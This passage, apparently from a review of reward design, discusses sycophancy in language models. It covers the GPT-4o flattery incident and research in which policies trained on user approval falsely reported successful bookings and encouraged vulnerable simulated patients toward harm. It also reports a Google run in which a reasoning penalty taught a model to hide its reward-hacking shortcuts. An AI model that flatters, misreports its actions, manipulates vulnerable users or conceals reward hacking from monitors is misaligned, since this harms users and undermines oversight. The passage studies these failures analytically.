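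The live comparison was a weak check on this reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two responses, and patterns of use. A policy trained to please users should do well on all of these, whether through better answers or flattery. The testers, a different kind of human anchor, judged the model's manner as a whole. Their opinions had not entered the reward, so the policy could not have learned to satisfy them.

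OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also planned an optional early-access phase for users to give direct feedback. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had still published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

### Other explanations for the flattery

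Besides the thumbs signal, the update included fresher training data and new ways of using memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have been enough to cause the problem. An OpenAI model designer quoted by Georgetown Law said the model had also launched with standing instructions that had unintended effects. This fits OpenAI's report that new instructions reduced much of the harm before it restored the old model.

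Memory may have contributed, although OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy only in some cases and had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models, without retraining them, on messages that invited agreement the user did not deserve. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different person, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. The profile's effect was more than twice the 2.95-point increase that the same researchers got from training a small model with rubrics that emphasised supportiveness and similar values. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, but the tests without retraining show that a chatbot can become more sycophantic without any change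 to its reward.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with up to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released the intermediate versions. Three benchmarks tested whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, adopts the user's stated opinions, or protects the user's self-image when giving advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show after preference training.

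Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered sycophancy in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions went from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which followed preference training.

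These results are good evidence that removing human preferences from the reward would not remove sycophancy. They are less informative about GPT-4o's update, because none of the three models learned from its own users' clicks, and OpenAI was comparing two versions of a model that had already been through every training stage. A model can acquire most of its sycophancy from example answers and still become noticeably more sycophantic when a developer adds a reward for approval.

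### Training on approval alone

An older experiment tested the extreme case, in which user approval is the whole reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on user ratings. A second language model simulated the users and rated how pleased they would be. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

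The policy started out safe in nearly all the settings, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When it had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. It encouraged simulated therapy patients who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because the researchers had designed these patients to reward encouragement. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

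The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy patients reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these patients from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Simple arithmetic explains why so small a minority can matter. Suppose a designer puts weight w on approval and 1 − w on a second score, such as an LLM judge's rating. With a vulnerable user, the harmful response earns the higher reward if:

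w × (gain in approval) > (1 − w) × (loss on the second score)

The proportion of vulnerable users does not appear in the formula, so if the policy can tell users apart, that proportion affects how often it encounters vulnerable users in training but not which response scores higher with them. If the harmful response gains 0.8 in approval and loses 0.4 on the second score, it scores higher overall whenever the approval weight w is above one third. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the policy usually has no information about who will rate its response.

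Williams and colleagues tested two ways of limiting the influence of approval without varying a weight. One was to mix in comparisons from existing safety datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour with the therapy patients hardly fell, probably because the safety data covered other conversations and approval was still the only reward on the therapy prompts. Meta's separate prompt sets have the same weakness. This suggests that a safety signal is more useful on the prompts where another signal might go wrong than on a separate set of prompts.

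The other method was a veto, in which the researchers excluded from training any conversation that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful. This often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, the policy stopped falsely reporting successful bookings and began steering users away from booking, which the veto model was less likely to catch.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained policy scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data made some scores better than the original's, even though the harmful behaviour remained.

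The users in this study were exaggerated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The results show what a policy can learn when user approval is exploitable, but they don't measure how often real users would give such approval. Still, the GPT-4o update five months later made the concern seem less hypothetical.

### Sweeps with automated signals

A sweep trains the same policy several times with different values of one setting. Most published sweeps relevant to composite rewards use only automated judgments. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) is a recent example that examines something close to the trade-off between warmth and substance. It trained language models as counsellors in motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that helps people find their own reasons to change. An AI judge chose one response from each pair, and the policy learned from these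 choices.

The trained counsellors became more attuned to the client but less persistent in pursuing the goal of the session. In paired comparisons, where 0.5 means no difference, they scored about 0.61 for attunement and 0.40 for persistence. The researchers tried five settings for the mixture of rejected responses in the training data, and no setting improved attunement without reducing persistence. When a judge from a different model family relabelled the data, the scores were 0.58 and 0.41, so the trade-off did not depend on one judge's preferences. The three middle settings had only one training run each, so the shape of the curve between the endpoints is uncertain.

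At one endpoint, where every rejected response was a scripted example of bad counselling, the policy learned to rank the good response above the bad one almost 80% of the time, but its own writing did not change. It already avoided responses like the scripted ones, so a larger weight on such data would probably have achieved little, just as a larger weight on a criterion that every response meets achieves nothing.

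*Think-with-Rubrics* combined two rewards, one for meeting the criteria in a reference rubric and the other for meeting those in a rubric the policy had written. Both rewards were based on a language model's judgments. The ratio between them varied over a fairly narrow range, from 5:3 to 3:5. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 41.5 on two tests of instruction following when trained with both rewards, compared with 39.1 when trained with the reference rubric alone.

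In these experiments, the size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effect. Hearts rose almost in step with their weight in Meta's experiment, while NVIDIA's length reward had nearly the same effect at 1 as at 0.5, and OpenAI's rule points for refusals did little to improve style until the researchers multiplied them by ten. None of the experiments varied the weight of a human-preference score against that of an LLM judge while holding everything else fixed. Doing so would provide the most direct evidence on the balance between the two.

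### A penalty on the wrong text

Changing which text a reward term applies to can matter as much as changing its weight. In October 2026 Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. A shortcut here is a form of reward hacking, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The run did not contribute to any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on its new model, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gave the measurements.

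During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, according to the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the policy took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning might have mistakenly concluded that the penalty was working.

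These figures give a rough idea of the penalty's effect. Suppose the policy took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number of shortcuts grew in line with the telltale features of its solutions. The shortcuts it mentioned would then have fallen by about a tenth, from 89 to 80, while those it concealed would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

Google also did a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the policy's reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same throughout training. The policy therefore probably stopped mentioning shortcuts because of the penalty, rather than because it became terser with practice.

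A composite reward with a human term could go wrong in the same way, even though the penalty was not a human-preference signal. If people rated reasoning along with answers and disliked reading about shortcuts, a preference model would learn to score honest reasoning lower. The developer would then lose one of the few ways to tell that the policy was exploiting the rest of the reward.

### Sweeps, live tests and incident reports

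A sweep is the best way to establish that a weight caused a change, because only the weight differs between runs. Its main limit is the computing it requires. Each of Meta's training runs occupied 256 high-end processors for one to two days, which helps explain why there were only three settings. With one run per setting, small differences may also come from chance in training. A sweep also shows changes only in the behaviours that someone measures. Han and colleagues discovered the goodbyes by reading responses, and counted them afterwards.

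Live tests measure the reactions of real users, which no simulation reproduces reliably. Han and colleagues found that their heart model predicted those reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained to win hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users left. They recommend using it to screen new models, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Those other checks are essential because a model can earn more hearts either by giving better responses or by saying goodbye more skilfully.

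An average over all users can also rise when a policy harms a few of them. Suppose 2% of users react favourably to harmful encouragement, and a new policy raises their approval rate from 20% to 90% without changing anyone else's. Overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, so the harmful policy scores better in the live test. Breaking the results down by type of user or conversation would help, but only if the developer guessed the right groups to examine.

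Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, at a scale that researchers can't reproduce, but they are much weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't disclose how it weighted the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how sycophantic GPT-4o would have become with the thumbs signal alone, or with half as much weight on it. Companies also write few reports about updates that went well. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its report on the incident, and nobody can estimate how often such a signal causes problems without knowing which of those updates used similar feedback.

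Google's account of its misplaced penalty is more useful in this respect, although it rests on a single small training run. It gives measurements from the start and end of training and a comparison run without the fault, which is most of what a planned experiment would have provided.
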